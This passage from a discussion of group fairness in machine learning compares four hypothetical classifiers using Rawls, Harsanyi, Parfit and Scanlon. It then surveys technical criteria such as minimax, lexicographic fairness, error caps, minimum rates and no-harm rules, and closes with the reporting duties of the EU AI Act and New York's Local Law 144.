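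The choice between Q and R has none of these features to a high degree. Someone who had to choose without knowing their own group could still look up the group sizes and learn that they have a 10% chance of being in the smallest. They would probably care about the extra eight or nine points of accuracy that Q gives the other groups, and if 76% accuracy is intolerable, 77% is hardly better. R would give them better odds of a correct answer than Q only if their chance of being in the smallest group were about 90% or higher. Q would give them better odds than P if that chance were above just 25%, so a fairly cautious person could reasonably choose Q over P.

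In *Some Reasons for the Maximin Criterion*, Rawls (1974) insists that maximin as a standard of equity and maximin as a rule for uncertain choices are "two very different things". He also has an argument from reciprocity, which does not depend on attitudes to risk. Nobody deserves to be born with more talent or into a richer family. If society maximises a weighted average of everyone's prospects, Rawls argues, it gives weight to further gains for people whom luck has already favoured, and so favours them twice.

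Otsuka (2025) points out in *Reciprocity, Justifiability to Each, and the Difference Principle* that Rawls measures mutual advantage from an equal division, not from what people have now. Among the four models, S is the equal division. Compared with S, model R gives the three groups 8, 4 and 1 extra points of accuracy, while Q gives them 17, 12 and 0. R is the only model that improves on S for every group. The largest group's nine-point drop from Q to R counts as a loss only if Q is the starting point, and on this view Q has no special standing. I find no better case for R in Rawls's work, though it depends on one extra correct answer per hundred people in the third group.

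Rawls himself raises the objection that it seems extraordinary for the justice of a billion-dollar gain by the better-off to depend on whether the worst-off gain or lose a penny. He answers that real societies do not present such choices. In his view, the better-off can gain only in ways that also help the worst-off, for instance by covering the cost of training, and education and competition keep narrowing the gaps. He also expects that raising the lowest position will usually raise the positions just above it.

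Classifiers have no such safeguards. R raises the smallest group's accuracy by one point but lowers the middle group's from 88% to 80%. Even an ordinary shared cut-off can produce the trade-offs that Rawls dismissed as abstract, as in the earlier example of a group that was hard to predict.

### Harsanyi's objection

The economist John Harsanyi had used a similar thought experiment before Rawls, but he rejected maximin. *Can the Maximin Principle Serve as a Basis for Morality?* (Harsanyi, 1975) imagines a New Yorker with two job offers, a dull and badly paid one at home and an excellent one in Chicago. Taking the Chicago job means catching a plane, which might crash. Someone who followed maximin would have to stay in New York, however small the risk, and could never cross a street. Harsanyi would instead maximise expected utility, which weights the utility of each outcome by its probability.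 For someone with an equal chance of being anyone in society, that means choosing the highest average utility.

In one of Harsanyi's moral examples, two patients have pneumonia, and there is only enough antibiotic for one. The first is otherwise healthy, while the second has terminal cancer and would live a few months longer with the drug. Under the difference principle, the second patient should get it. Harsanyi is most disturbed by the principle's absolute priority for the worst-off person, whose slightest interest overrides the most important interests of everyone else.

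Rawls thought that denying someone priority because others would benefit more treats that person merely as a means. Harsanyi replied that declining to give someone a resource they had no prior right to is not the same as using them. If it were, he added, giving absolute priority to one person's trivial need would use everyone else even more.

Harsanyi's rule also has a drawback, since it can favor a model with a high error rate in a small group. Someone with an equal chance of being any of the 1,000 people faces a 9.0% risk of error under P, 10.2% under Q and 17.9% under R. If all errors do equal harm, the rule selects P, which has a 30% error rate in the smallest group. It would select Q over P only if errors in that group did more than three times as much harm as errors elsewhere, and R over Q only if they did more than 78 times as much.

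Philosophers still disagree about what people would choose behind the veil. Motchoulski and Smolenski (2019), in *Principles of Collective Choice and Constraints of Fairness*, defend the difference principle against Johan Gustafsson. They argue that he begs the question in favour of utilitarianism by assuming in his models that what is rational for one person is also rational for a group.

Rawls answered Harsanyi's medical example by saying that maximin is "a macro not a micro principle", unsuited to how a doctor should treat patients. Harsanyi called this defence "singularly inept". A government can face the doctor's choice when it divides a health budget among hundreds of thousands of patients, and he asked how many people it takes for a different morality to apply. Rawls's distinction makes more sense if it is about the kind of institution rather than the number of people. A constitution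 or an economic system shapes whole lives from the start, which one doctor's decision usually does not. But the health budget also belongs to a major institution, so this reading does not answer Harsanyi's objection there.

If Rawls's reply to Harsanyi works, it probably exempts a single hospital's diagnostic model from maximin, just as it exempts the doctor in Harsanyi's example. Rawls's theory then gives developers no direct support for judging that model by its worst group. If the reply fails, Harsanyi's examples count against maximin in general.

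Harsanyi did accept maximin as a practical approximation, for example in studies of income tax, because it requires less detailed comparison of how much different people benefit. A developer could also use worst-group accuracy as an approximation and set it aside when it leads to a choice like R.

### Equality or priority

Some people would choose R because they care about equality, and others because they care about the people who are worst served. Parfit (1995), in *Equality or Priority?*, shows that these are different reasons. He begins with a case from the philosopher Thomas Nagel, who imagines having one healthy child and one with a painful handicap. Moving to a suburb would benefit the healthy child substantially more than moving to a city would benefit the child with the handicap. Nagel thinks it is more urgent to help the child with the handicap, though other considerations could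 outweigh that urgency.

An egalitarian might argue for putting the worst-off group first because it is bad in itself if some people are worse off than others. Parfit calls this the telic view. Its main difficulty is the levelling-down objection. If inequality is bad in itself, then blinding everyone who can see would make the world better in one way, although it would help no blind person. Critics object that nothing about this result would be good. Egalitarians who also value well-being agree that blinding people would be wrong, but they must still say that the result would be better in one way.

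Egalitarians have several replies:

- **Accept the conclusion.** Larry Temkin, whom Parfit quotes, believes that a world where only some people are blind is in one respect worse than a world where everyone is. He would still not blind anybody, because "equality is not all that matters".
- **Object to injustice instead of inequality.** On what Parfit calls the deontic view, inequality matters when it results from wrongdoing. People who hold this view can say that there is a reason to remove an inequality only when doing so helps the worse-off.
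- **Count inequality as a harm to the worse-off.** Levelling down would then benefit them in one way. In *Another Defence of the Priority View*, Parfit answers that it was not bad for Europeans, before anyone had crossed the Atlantic, if unknown people in America were better off.

Parfit's alternative is the priority view, on which benefiting people matters more the worse off they are. He compares it to altitude. People high on a mountain find it hard to breathe, but not because others are lower down. In the same way, how much a benefit matters on the priority view depends on how badly off the person is in absolute terms, not relative to others, so levelling down is not good in any way.

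Temkin and Parfit could both prefer Q to S, so their dispute matters more for the choice between Q and R. Moving from Q to R narrows the gap between the largest and smallest groups from 17 points to seven, but nine of those ten points come from lower accuracy for the largest group. A telic egalitarian counts the whole narrowing as an improvement in one respect, to weigh against the 78 extra errors. Someone who holds the priority view counts only the one-point gain for the smallest group as an improvement.

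That gain is unlikely to be enough. On the priority view, large enough benefits to better-off people can outweigh a small benefit to the worst-off. R also lowers the middle group's accuracy to 80%, close to the smallest group's 77%. If accuracy measures how well off people are, someone who gives extra weight to errors in a group at 77% should give nearly as much to errors in a group at 80%. The case for Q over P is stronger, because P leaves the smallest group at 70% and the other two at 90% or more.

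Worst-group accuracy is an extreme form of priority for the worse off, with all the weight on the group that has the lowest accuracy. No loss elsewhere can outweigh a gain for that group unless another group falls below it. Like Parfit's priority view, it never treats levelling down as an improvement. But it weights a group by its rank rather than by how badly off its members are in absolute terms. A group at 76% has all the weight if it is lowest and none if another group is at 75%, even though its own members are served no better.

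Mittelstadt and colleagues note that levelling down also conflicts with sufficientarianism, the view that what matters is whether people have enough.

### The strongest complaint, and whether numbers count

All the totals so far add up errors across people, which some philosophers reject. The classic source is T. M. Scanlon's essay "Contractualism and utilitarianism", in Sen and Williams's collection *Utilitarianism and beyond*. On Scanlon's view, an act is wrong if it breaks rules that nobody could reasonably reject. Each person objects on their own behalf, so many people's small complaints do not automatically outweigh one person's large complaint.

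This sounds favourable to small groups, but it does not favour R. Before a model is in use, nobody knows whom it will misjudge, so a person's complaint can only be about their chance of a correct answer. One way to measure the complaint is to compare that chance with the best that any of the four models offers their group:

| Model | Complaint in largest group (points) | In middle group | In smallest group | Strongest complaint |
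|---|---|---|---|---|
| P | 0 | 0 | 7 | 7 |
| Q | 2 | 2 | 1 | 2 |
| R | 11 | 10 | 0 | 11 |
| S | 19 | 14 | 1 | 19 |

The strongest complaint against Q is weaker than the strongest complaint against any other option, so Q should be chosen. Minimax regret uses the same calculation, so it has a moral argument behind it as well as a statistical one. This argument also favours Q over P without counting how many people are in each group.

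A defender of R can answer that a complaint is stronger when it comes from someone who is badly served. If Q and R are the only options, a member of the smallest group would lose one point under Q, and a member of the largest group would lose nine under R. The stronger complaint would favor R only if a point mattered more than nine times as much to the first person as to the second.

Once the model has made its mistakes, however, everyone it misjudged may have an equally strong complaint. On balance, R spares one person in the smallest group and harms 78 others. If the number of complaints matters, Q is clearly better. Otherwise, the one complaint balances the 78, and there is no reason to prefer either model.

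Limited aggregation, which Hart (2024) discusses in *Limited aggregation's non-fatal non-dilemma*, lies between these positions. On this view, weaker complaints can add up against a stronger one only if they are serious enough by comparison. No number of headaches outweighs a death, for example, but many broken legs might. When all errors do similar harm, the 78 complaints therefore outweigh the one. R becomes defensible if the one error it prevents is a missed cancer and the 78 it adds are unnecessary blood tests. Accuracy counts all errors equally, so a developer would have to establish the difference in harm separately.

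### Whether theories of justice apply to a classifier

Rawls limited his theory to the "basic structure" of society, meaning the main political, legal and economic institutions and how they shape people's prospects in life. He warned that his principles may not work for private associations. *Developing a Philosophical Framework for Fair Machine Learning* (2022) therefore objects that researchers have borrowed principles for whole societies when they need principles for individual actions. The Prindle Institute (2026), a US ethics centre, uses the same restriction to raise the possibility that algorithms can never be fully fair.

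Those who apply Rawls's maximin rule to machine learning have some support in his text. He expected a suitably modified version of his theory to help with other questions of justice, and he accepted that race and sex can define relevant social positions when basic rights are unequal. A model that courts, tax offices or police forces use across a country is arguably part of how the basic structure works. This defence does not cover a shop's music recommender, which is outside the basic structure and whose mistakes are too minor to make maximin reasonable.

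*MinMax fairness* (Barsotti and Koçer, 2022) presents the minimax rule as a solution to algorithmic bias based on Rawls's theory. *RAWLSNET* (2021) draws instead on fair equality of opportunity, the idea that people with the same talent and motivation should have the same prospects whatever their background. For a hiring model, this principle may be more faithful to Rawls, since he ranks it above the difference principle.

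Even if Rawls's principle covers a public system, it applies to institutions taken together. Rawls considers it a mistake to require each transaction to be just on its own. For example, he would allow free trade even if workers in one industry lose from it, as long as it is better for the least advantaged overall. A developer who thinks this way could help the smallest group without choosing R, by choosing Q and having a person recheck that group's 100 cases. If the check corrected two of the 24 errors, accuracy for the group would be 78%, higher than under R, and the other groups would lose only their share of the cost.

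Franke (2024), in *Rawlsian Algorithmic Fairness and a Missing Aggregation Property of the Difference Principle*, raises a related problem. As *Towards Just AI Systems* explains it, satisfying the difference principle in each model does not guarantee that society as a whole satisfies it. Suppose a clinic needs one model for skin disease and one for heart disease, and can choose between two versions of each:

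| Model | Older patients | Younger patients |
|---|---|---|
| Skin, version 1 | 80% | 80% |
| Skin, version 2 | 78% | 94% |
| Heart, version 1 | 80% | 80% |
| Heart, version 2 | 94% | 78% |

If the clinic judges each case separately by worst-group accuracy, it chooses version 1 both times, and each age group gets an average accuracy of 80%. If it chose version 2 both times, each group would average 86%. In *Fairness and Aggregation*, Paseau and Saunders (2015) describe the general pattern, in which two unfair distributions can cancel out and two fair ones can combine into an unfair whole.

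Defenders can reply that an accurate skin test does not make up for a missed heart condition, so some goods need separate protection. *Towards Just AI Systems* takes the middle position that maximin rules for single models are valuable but do not amount to Rawlsian justice. A response to Franke, *If the Difference Principle Won't Make a Real Difference in Algorithmic Fairness* (2024), likewise argues that applying the difference principle locally is not enough to make society fair.

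The difference principle concerns people's prospects over a lifetime, measured in "primary goods" such as income, wealth and rights. The group for which a model is least accurate may be doing well by that standard. In Martinez and colleagues' census experiment, men had the lower accuracy, so minimax training slightly helped men and slightly hurt women.

A developer could also defend helping the lowest-scoring group in such cases by appealing to urgency. Parfit distinguishes priority for people with worse lives from priority for more urgent needs. He imagines a choice between treating a painful illness that sometimes affects the rich and subsidising seaside holidays for the poor. Someone might put the illness first, even if treating it brings less benefit. Parfit does not find that view absurd, but he says it is not egalitarian in any way. The developer could similarly argue that a missed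 diagnosis is urgent whoever suffers it, but this argument supports priority for patients in every group whose illness the model misses, rather than for one group as a whole.

A group's accuracy is an average, so it can hide members whom the model serves much worse. Averaging alone does not make worst-group accuracy inconsistent with Rawls's view. According to *Who are the least advantaged?* (2006), Rawls gives priority to the total or average benefits of the least advantaged group, which includes more than the very worst-off individuals.

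Rawls's worst-off group consists of people who are badly off, whereas a group defined by race or sex usually includes people who are doing well and leaves out others who are not. If the worst-off are simply the people whom the model misjudges, there are many more of them under R than under Q, 179 compared with 102. Most of them are outside the smallest group, 156 under R and 78 under Q.

### The argument from past injustice

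None of these comparisons depends on how the groups came to be served unequally. According to Parfit, Robert Nozick objected to this whole approach on the grounds that nobody can tell what justice requires from the pattern of benefits without knowing people's histories. Parfit sets the objection aside and considers only cases where nobody has a special claim. Rawls also mostly leaves out compensation for past wrongs, because he is asking what a society would be like if everyone acted justly.

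Whether a transfer is justified can depend on past events. A thief must return a stolen coat even if he would get more use from it than its owner. Suppose hospitals once turned away members of the smallest group, and a model now predicts badly for them because it has few of their records. The larger groups owe part of their advantage to that exclusion. A comparison of future errors favours Q, but members of the smallest group can argue that they have a claim to better service and that the others were never entitled to their full advantage. On that argument, a developer may accept more errors for the larger groups than their gain would otherwise justify.

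Historical arguments do not always support putting the group with the lowest accuracy first. That group may score badly because its outcomes are hard to predict or its test sample was small, while a group that suffered serious discrimination scores higher. History can also support giving priority to the better-served group, for example if its members volunteered their data for research on the understanding that it would improve their care.

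It also matters who is made worse off. The people whom R newly misjudges may have had no part in the exclusion, and some may belong to a middle group that also suffered from it. The hospitals that turned patients away, or the governments that allowed them to, have a clearer duty to put things right.

R would also be poor compensation. If the smallest group would have had 88% accuracy with complete records, the exclusion lowered its accuracy by 12 points, and moving from Q to R restores one of them. Paying to collect the missing records, or to have doctors recheck the group's results, could restore much more without causing 78 errors for other people.

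## Other criteria that limit the cost to other groups

A developer may want to give the smallest group some priority without adding 78 errors elsewhere to remove one. Researchers have proposed several criteria that might allow this. Most of them use error instead of accuracy, so here are the four hypothetical models with each group's error rate:

| Model | Largest group (600) | Middle group (300) | Smallest group (100) | Average error | Total errors |
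|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| P | 5% | 10% | 30% | 9.0% | 90 |
| Q | 7% | 12% | 24% | 10.2% | 102 |
| R | 16% | 20% | 23% | 17.9% | 179 |
| S | 24% | 24% | 24% | 24.0% | 240 |

### Minimax without needless losses

Martinez and colleagues minimise the highest group error, but only among Pareto-efficient models:

$$\min_{h \in F}\ \max_k\ \text{err}_k(h),$$

where $F$ is the Pareto front. As the first section explained, this answers the complaint about needless losses by ruling out S, but the developer still picks R. The restriction changes the choice only if R isn't available. Q and S would then tie under plain minimax, and the developer would have to pick Q.

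If each group's loss is strictly convex (roughly, bowl-shaped with no flat directions), every minimax model is Pareto-efficient, because there can be only one. Tanji, Vaiter and Laguel (2026) state in *Fairness-Informed Pareto Optimization* that convexity is enough, but that is not quite right, because a convex loss can have flat directions. Suppose a model has two adjustable numbers, $a$ and $b$, and the loss is $1 + a^2$ for group 1 and $b^2$ for group 2. Both losses are convex. Any model with $a = 0$ and $b$ between −1 and 1 has a highest group loss of 1, the lowest possible, but only $b = 0$ is best for group 2.

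### Lexicographic fairness

Diana, Gill and colleagues (2021), in *Lexicographically Fair Learning*, ask why a developer should stop putting badly served groups first after dealing with the worst one. Lexicographic fairness minimises the highest group error, then the second-highest among the models that achieve this, and so on. Dictionaries order words in the same way, comparing second letters only when the first letters match. If $\text{err}_{(j)}(h)$ is a model's $j$-th highest group error and $H_0$ contains every available model, step $j$ is

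$$\gamma_j = \min_{h \in H_{j-1}} \text{err}_{(j)}(h), \qquad H_j = \{h \in H_{j-1} : \text{err}_{(j)}(h) = \gamma_j\}.$$

In the example, R wins at step 1, so the later steps change nothing. Without R, Q would beat S at step 2, 12% against 24%. The rule therefore prevents needless losses but does not limit transfers.

Lexicographic fairness can even require more errors in total. Suppose two models both have an error rate of 24% in the smallest group. The first has error rates of 5% in the largest group and 22% in the middle group, and the second has 15% and 16%. Lexicographic fairness favours the second, which makes 18 fewer errors in the middle group but 60 more in the largest. Breaking the tie by average error would favour the first, which makes fewer errors in total.

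The exact rule is also unstable, as Diana and colleagues show with two models and three groups. Here is their example with a difference of one percentage point in group 1:

| | Group 1 | Group 2 | Group 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model 1 | 50% | 50% | 0% |
| Model 2 | 51% | 0% | 50% |
| Coin toss between them | 50.5% | 25% | 25% |

Only model 1 keeps the highest error at 50%, so the exact rule selects it. But a developer who has to estimate the lowest possible maximum from a sample might get 50.5%. The coin toss then qualifies too, and the rule selects it because its second-highest error is lower. An estimation error of half a percentage point has therefore raised group 3's error from zero to 25% and halved group 2's.

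They accept any model that satisfies the rule for some set of small allowances, one at each step. If the allowances can be as large as half a point, both model 1 and the coin toss qualify. Among the four hypothetical models, allowances of up to one point would make Q acceptable as well as R. The developer could then choose either a model that makes 102 errors or one that makes 179.

Diana and colleagues also had to adapt the rule for training, because a limit on the second-highest error can fail when a developer chooses at random between models. If one model has errors of 50% and 0% in two groups and another has 0% and 50%, each has a second-highest error of zero, but a coin toss between them raises it to 25%. They therefore limit the highest single error, then the highest sum of any two errors, then of any three, and so on. In its exact form, this is equivalent to the original rule, and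 any mixture of models that meet the limits also meets them. With 20 groups there are over a million limits, but the program can find the most violated one just by sorting the groups by error.

### A cap on every group's error

In the relaxed rule from their paper on minimax fairness, Diana and colleagues minimise average error while keeping every group's error at or below a cap, $\gamma$:

$$\min_h\ \text{err}(h) \quad \text{subject to} \quad \text{err}_k(h) \le \gamma \ \text{ for every group } k.$$

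A developer with a cap of 25% picks Q. Other caps give these results:

| Cap | Model | Total errors |
|---|---|---|
| 30% or higher | P | 90 |
| From 24% to just under 30% | Q | 102 |
| From 23% to just under 24% | R | 179 |
| Below 23% | None available | – |

This partly answers both complaints, though the developer still has to choose the cap. Minimising average error rules out needless losses, and the developer can forgo the last point of improvement for the smallest group after seeing that it would add 77 errors overall.

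To train under a cap, the algorithm adds a penalty $\lambda_k$ to each group's usual weight. Penalties start at zero, and after each round the program updates them:

$$\lambda_k \leftarrow \max\big(0,\ \lambda_k + \eta\,(\text{err}_k - \gamma)\big).$$

A group gains weight while its error is above the cap and loses that extra weight when its error is below the cap. As with MinimaxFair, the output is a random mixture of models. With a cap of 25%, the best mixture uses Q five-sixths of the time and P one-sixth. The smallest group's expected error is then exactly 25%, and the expected total is 100 errors instead of Q's 102. The published guarantee is very weak because it requires about 16.5 million rounds for three groups and a tolerance of five percentage points, compared with 220 for MinimaxFair.

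The same method can cap one kind of error. Diana and colleagues tried this on the COMPAS arrest records, where a false positive is a person wrongly predicted to reoffend, which could lead to wrongful imprisonment. They minimised overall error under different caps on the highest false positive rate for any group. Minimising that rate alone would be pointless, because a model that never predicts reoffending has a rate of zero. On the training data, the highest rate was around 37% with no cap, and overall error was 39% with a cap of 5% and 44% with a cap of zero.

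These figures imply that the model under the 5% cap misses most people who reoffend. A model that clears everyone is wrong only about those who reoffend, so reoffenders probably made up about 44% of the defendants. Under the cap, false positives can account for at most about three points of the 39% error. The other 36 points come from people who reoffended but whom the model cleared, about four-fifths of all reoffenders. Some of these errors may harm future victims, who do not belong to any of the groups that the developer compares.

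### Minimum rates

Mittelstadt and colleagues propose setting a minimum instead of a maximum. Under a "minimum rate constraint", the developer maximises accuracy while ensuring that

$$\text{rate}_k(h) \ge c \quad \text{for every group } k.$$

If the rate is accuracy, a minimum of $c$ is the same as a cap of $1 - c$ on error, so a minimum of 75% leads to Q. But Mittelstadt and colleagues would choose the rate according to the harm. For cancer screening, it might be the true positive rate, since the main danger is a missed case. For a police system that might mistake someone for a known person of interest, it might be precision or the true negative rate.

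An experiment on census data compared minimum rates with parity, where the rate was the share of each sex that a model predicted to have a high income. Tightening parity kept lowering the rate for men. Raising the minimum increased the rate for women until it reached the rate for men, and then both rose together. This avoided levelling down on the training data, but it typically reduced overall accuracy more than parity did for the same reduction in the gap. A very high minimum would make the model useless, because it would predict high incomes for most people when over 75% of the people in the data did not have them.

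Delaney and colleagues measured what higher minimums cost on CelebA, the set of celebrity portraits. They required a minimum true positive rate for both sexes, and averaged accuracy over 26 attributes:

| Method | Minimum of 50% | Minimum of 75% | Minimum of 90% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 89.0% | 84.5% | 77.6% |
| Adversarial training | 87.8% | 82.4% | 75.2% |
| OxonFair | 89.9% | 87.3% | 81.8% |

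With OxonFair, raising the minimum from 50% to 75% lowered accuracy by 2.6 points, and raising it to 90% lowered accuracy by another 5.5. OxonFair had an advantage because it could adjust its decisions using an estimate of each person's sex from the photograph. The other methods had to move one shared threshold until both sexes reached the minimum.

A minimum does not protect groups that are already above it. Delaney and colleagues warn that a group's true positive rate can fall towards the minimum if this makes the model more accurate overall. An optional setting in their toolkit prevents this by allowing the share of positive predictions only to rise. Raising the true positive rate also usually means more false alarms for the group the developer wants to help. Mittelstadt and colleagues accept this only if someone pays for the extra follow-up, such as more frequent cancer screening.

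Delaney and colleagues point out that when follow-up is limited, making the lowest true positive rate as high as possible gives the same result as parity. Suppose a clinic can see only 40% of patients. It can keep raising the lowest rate by moving appointments from better-served groups until the rates are equal.

### How much is enough, and how to check it

Mittelstadt and colleagues do not say what the minimum should be. They regard it as a moral decision that depends on what the model is used for, and think developers should not base it on mathematical convenience. In the example, each one-point increase in the minimum changes the result, from Q at 76% to R at 77% and no model at 78%.

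Himmelreich, Lum and colleagues (2024), in *The Intersectionality Problem for Algorithmic Fairness*, connect minimums to sufficiency, the view that fairness means everyone having enough, and insist on the same minimum for every group. An earlier rule, by contrast, multiplied each group's gap from the average by the group's share of the population. With a tolerance of 1%, it would not protect a group making up less than 1% of people.

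They also allow for chance, which matters when groups are small. If group $k$ has $n_k$ members in the test, they compare the minimum $c$ with one end of the range

$$\text{acc}_k \pm 1.64\sqrt{\frac{\text{acc}_k(1-\text{acc}_k)}{n_k}}.$$

Their "optimist" presumes that a model is fair and rejects it only if the upper end is below $c$ for some group. Their "pessimist" presumes that it is unfair and accepts it only if the lower end is above $c$ for every group. If the four hypothetical models' scores come from a test of 1,000 people, each test gives the highest minimum that a model can pass:

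| Model | Measured lowest accuracy | Optimist | Pessimist |
|---|---|---|---|
| P | 70% | 77.5% | 62.5% |
| Q | 76% | 83.0% | 69.0% |
| R | 77% | 83.8% | 70.1% |
| S | 76% | 78.9% | 69.0% |

If the minimum is 75%, the optimist accepts all four models and the pessimist rejects them all. The pessimist would accept Q only if the test included about 4,900 people from the smallest group instead of 100, assuming Q's measured accuracy for that group stayed at 76%.

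The optimist's test could reward a developer for not collecting data, because a small sample makes it hard to prove that a model falls short. In experiments on benchmark datasets, Himmelreich and colleagues found that both scores tended to rise as they added data, apparently because the models improved. More data doesn't improve a finished model, so a developer who is testing one still has an incentive to collect less.

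### No group worse off than before

A cap or a minimum limits how badly a model can serve any group, but not how much a group can lose. Ustun, Liu and Parkes (2019), in *Fairness without Harm*, start from the medical principle of doing no harm. Let $h_0$ be a model that ignores group membership, and $h_k$ the model that the developer assigns to group $k$. Their "rationality" condition is

$$\text{err}_k(h_k) \le \text{err}_k(h_0) \quad \text{for every group } k.$$

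They add "envy-freeness", which means that no group would get better predictions from another group's model.

If everyone has to share a model and P is already in use, the developer must keep P, because each alternative has more errors in the largest group. The result depends on the starting point:

| Model already in use | Models that make no group worse off |
|---|---|
| P | P |
| Q | Q |
| R | R |
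| S | Q, R, S |

Applied this way, the rule forbids any change that helps one group but harms another, so it protects the groups the existing model favours. If P serves the smallest group badly because hospitals once turned its members away, the rule still forbids improving that group's accuracy if doing so would lower the largest group's accuracy by two percentage points. Minimax regret doesn't depend on the existing model in this way, because it compares each group's error with the best available result for that group.

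A developer could relax the rule by allowing each group to lose up to two points of accuracy. Starting from P, that would permit Q but not R, which adds 11 points of error in the largest group and 10 in the middle one. Unlike a cap on error, this limits the size of the loss directly. But someone still has to choose the allowance, and small losses could add up if the developer resets the starting point with every new version.

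Ustun and colleagues designed their rule for cases where each group can have its own model. The developer could then use P for the two larger groups and R for the smallest. This would make 83 errors, fewer than any of the four shared models, and leave no group worse off than under P. A no-harm rule therefore does not have to preserve the existing model when the law allows separate predictions and there are enough data.

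In one example, two groups of about 600 people have opposite patterns. Separate models have an error of about 33% in each group. A shared model trained in the ordinary way fits the slightly larger group, so its error is 33% for that group but 67% for the other. Requiring equal accuracy from a shared model gives an error of 50% for both. Compared with ordinary training, separate models halve the smaller group's error without raising the larger group's, while requiring equal accuracy raises the larger group's error by 17 points.

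New cases may still reveal harm that was not visible in the training data. Ustun and colleagues prove that both conditions hold with probability at least $1 - \delta$ if every group has at least

$$n_k \ge \frac{64 \ln |H| + 4 \ln(2K^2/\delta)}{\hat\varepsilon_k^2}$$

members, where $|H|$ is the number of candidate models, $K$ is the number of groups, and $\hat\varepsilon_k$ is the smallest advantage of a group's own model over the alternatives in training. With three groups, a million candidates, a ten-point advantage and 95% confidence, that is about 91,000 people per group. This is a worst-case figure, and smaller samples may well be enough. The researchers' procedure therefore separates groups step by step and uses held-out data to discard divisions that appear to harm someone. *Demographic-Agnostic Fairness without Harm* (2025) aims to avoid harm without access to group labels.

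### Extra weight for worse-off groups

Another approach permits transfers but sets an exchange rate. If every error in the smallest group counts as $w$ errors elsewhere, the developer minimises

$$\text{errors in the other groups} + w \times \text{errors in the smallest group}.$$

As in the discussion of Harsanyi's rule, P is best if $w$ is below 3, Q if it is between 3 and 78, and R if it is above 78. The developer never chooses S, so the rule avoids needless losses as well as limiting transfers. The rule doesn't set the weight, but anyone who picks R has to defend a weight above 78.

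A fixed weight gives priority to a named group, however well the model serves it. To follow the priority view more closely, the weight should depend on how badly off a group is. One way is to minimise

$$\sum_k n_k\, \text{err}_k(h)^q.$$

When $q$ is 1, this is the total number of errors, and the developer picks P. When $q$ is 2, a small rise in error counts twice as much for a group at 24% as for an equally large group at 12%. Q then has the lowest total, 13.0, compared with 13.5 for P and 32.7 for R. The developer switches from P to Q when $q$ reaches just under 1.9, and from Q to R when it reaches about 11.8. As $q$ increases without limit, the rule approaches minimax.

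Tanji and colleagues discuss a related compromise between average and worst-group error, in which the developer prepares for the worst mix of groups within a limited range rather than for a population made up entirely of one group. For example, suppose any group could become up to $f$ times as common as it is now. In the example, P has the lowest worst-case average error if $f$ is below 2.5, Q if it is between 2.5 and about 8.9, and R above that. The developer can base $f$ partly on evidence about how the population might change.

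All three versions give extra weight to high error, whatever its cause. Extra weight on a group whose outcomes are hard to predict can therefore still increase error for other groups, though a moderate weight limits the increase.

### A 2026 comparison of Pareto-efficient methods

Tanji and colleagues' method, BADR, finds the group weights automatically instead of having developers choose them in advance. It trains a model with one set of weights, measures the model's unfairness with a score the developer has chosen, and adjusts the weights to improve that score. Because it changes only how much each group counts, it avoids the levelling down that can occur when developers add a fairness penalty to training. In tests of such penalties on US employment data, with men and women as the groups, the resulting models were far from the Pareto front.

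The researchers compared BADR with minimax training, ordinary training, balanced sampling and another Pareto-efficient method on real datasets, using seven measures of unfairness. They report that BADR reduced unfairness on the chosen measure without reducing accuracy on new data. They also repeat the common objection that minimax training can focus too much on one group when there are many.

BADR is the only method in this comparison that trains for the measure used to score it, which gives it an advantage. The result also does not show that other groups lost less. If a developer used BADR to choose among P, Q and R by the gap between the highest and lowest error, the choice would be R, which has a gap of seven points compared with 17 for Q. Staying on the Pareto front prevents losses that help no other group, but how much some groups lose for others to gain depends on the unfairness measure.

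### What the law asks developers to report

The EU's Artificial Intelligence Act, as adopted in 2024, requires technical documentation for high-risk systems to report accuracy both overall and for the specific groups of people on whom the developer intends the system to be used. It sets no numerical minimum for any group. Most duties for high-risk systems were originally due to begin in August 2026, but in November 2025 the European Commission proposed delaying them.

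New York City's Local Law 144, which the city began enforcing in July 2023, requires employers who use certain automated hiring tools to publish a summary of a bias audit. The auditor divides the selection rate for each group, including combinations of sex and ethnicity, by the rate for the group that the tool selects most often. The law does not require any particular ratio.

New York's ratio measures selection rates rather than accuracy, but a ratio of accuracies has a similar weakness. Dividing the lowest group accuracy by the highest gives 0.74 for P, 0.82 for Q, 0.92 for R and 1.00 for S, so the model with the most errors gets the best ratio. Publishing each group's accuracy alongside the ratio would show this.
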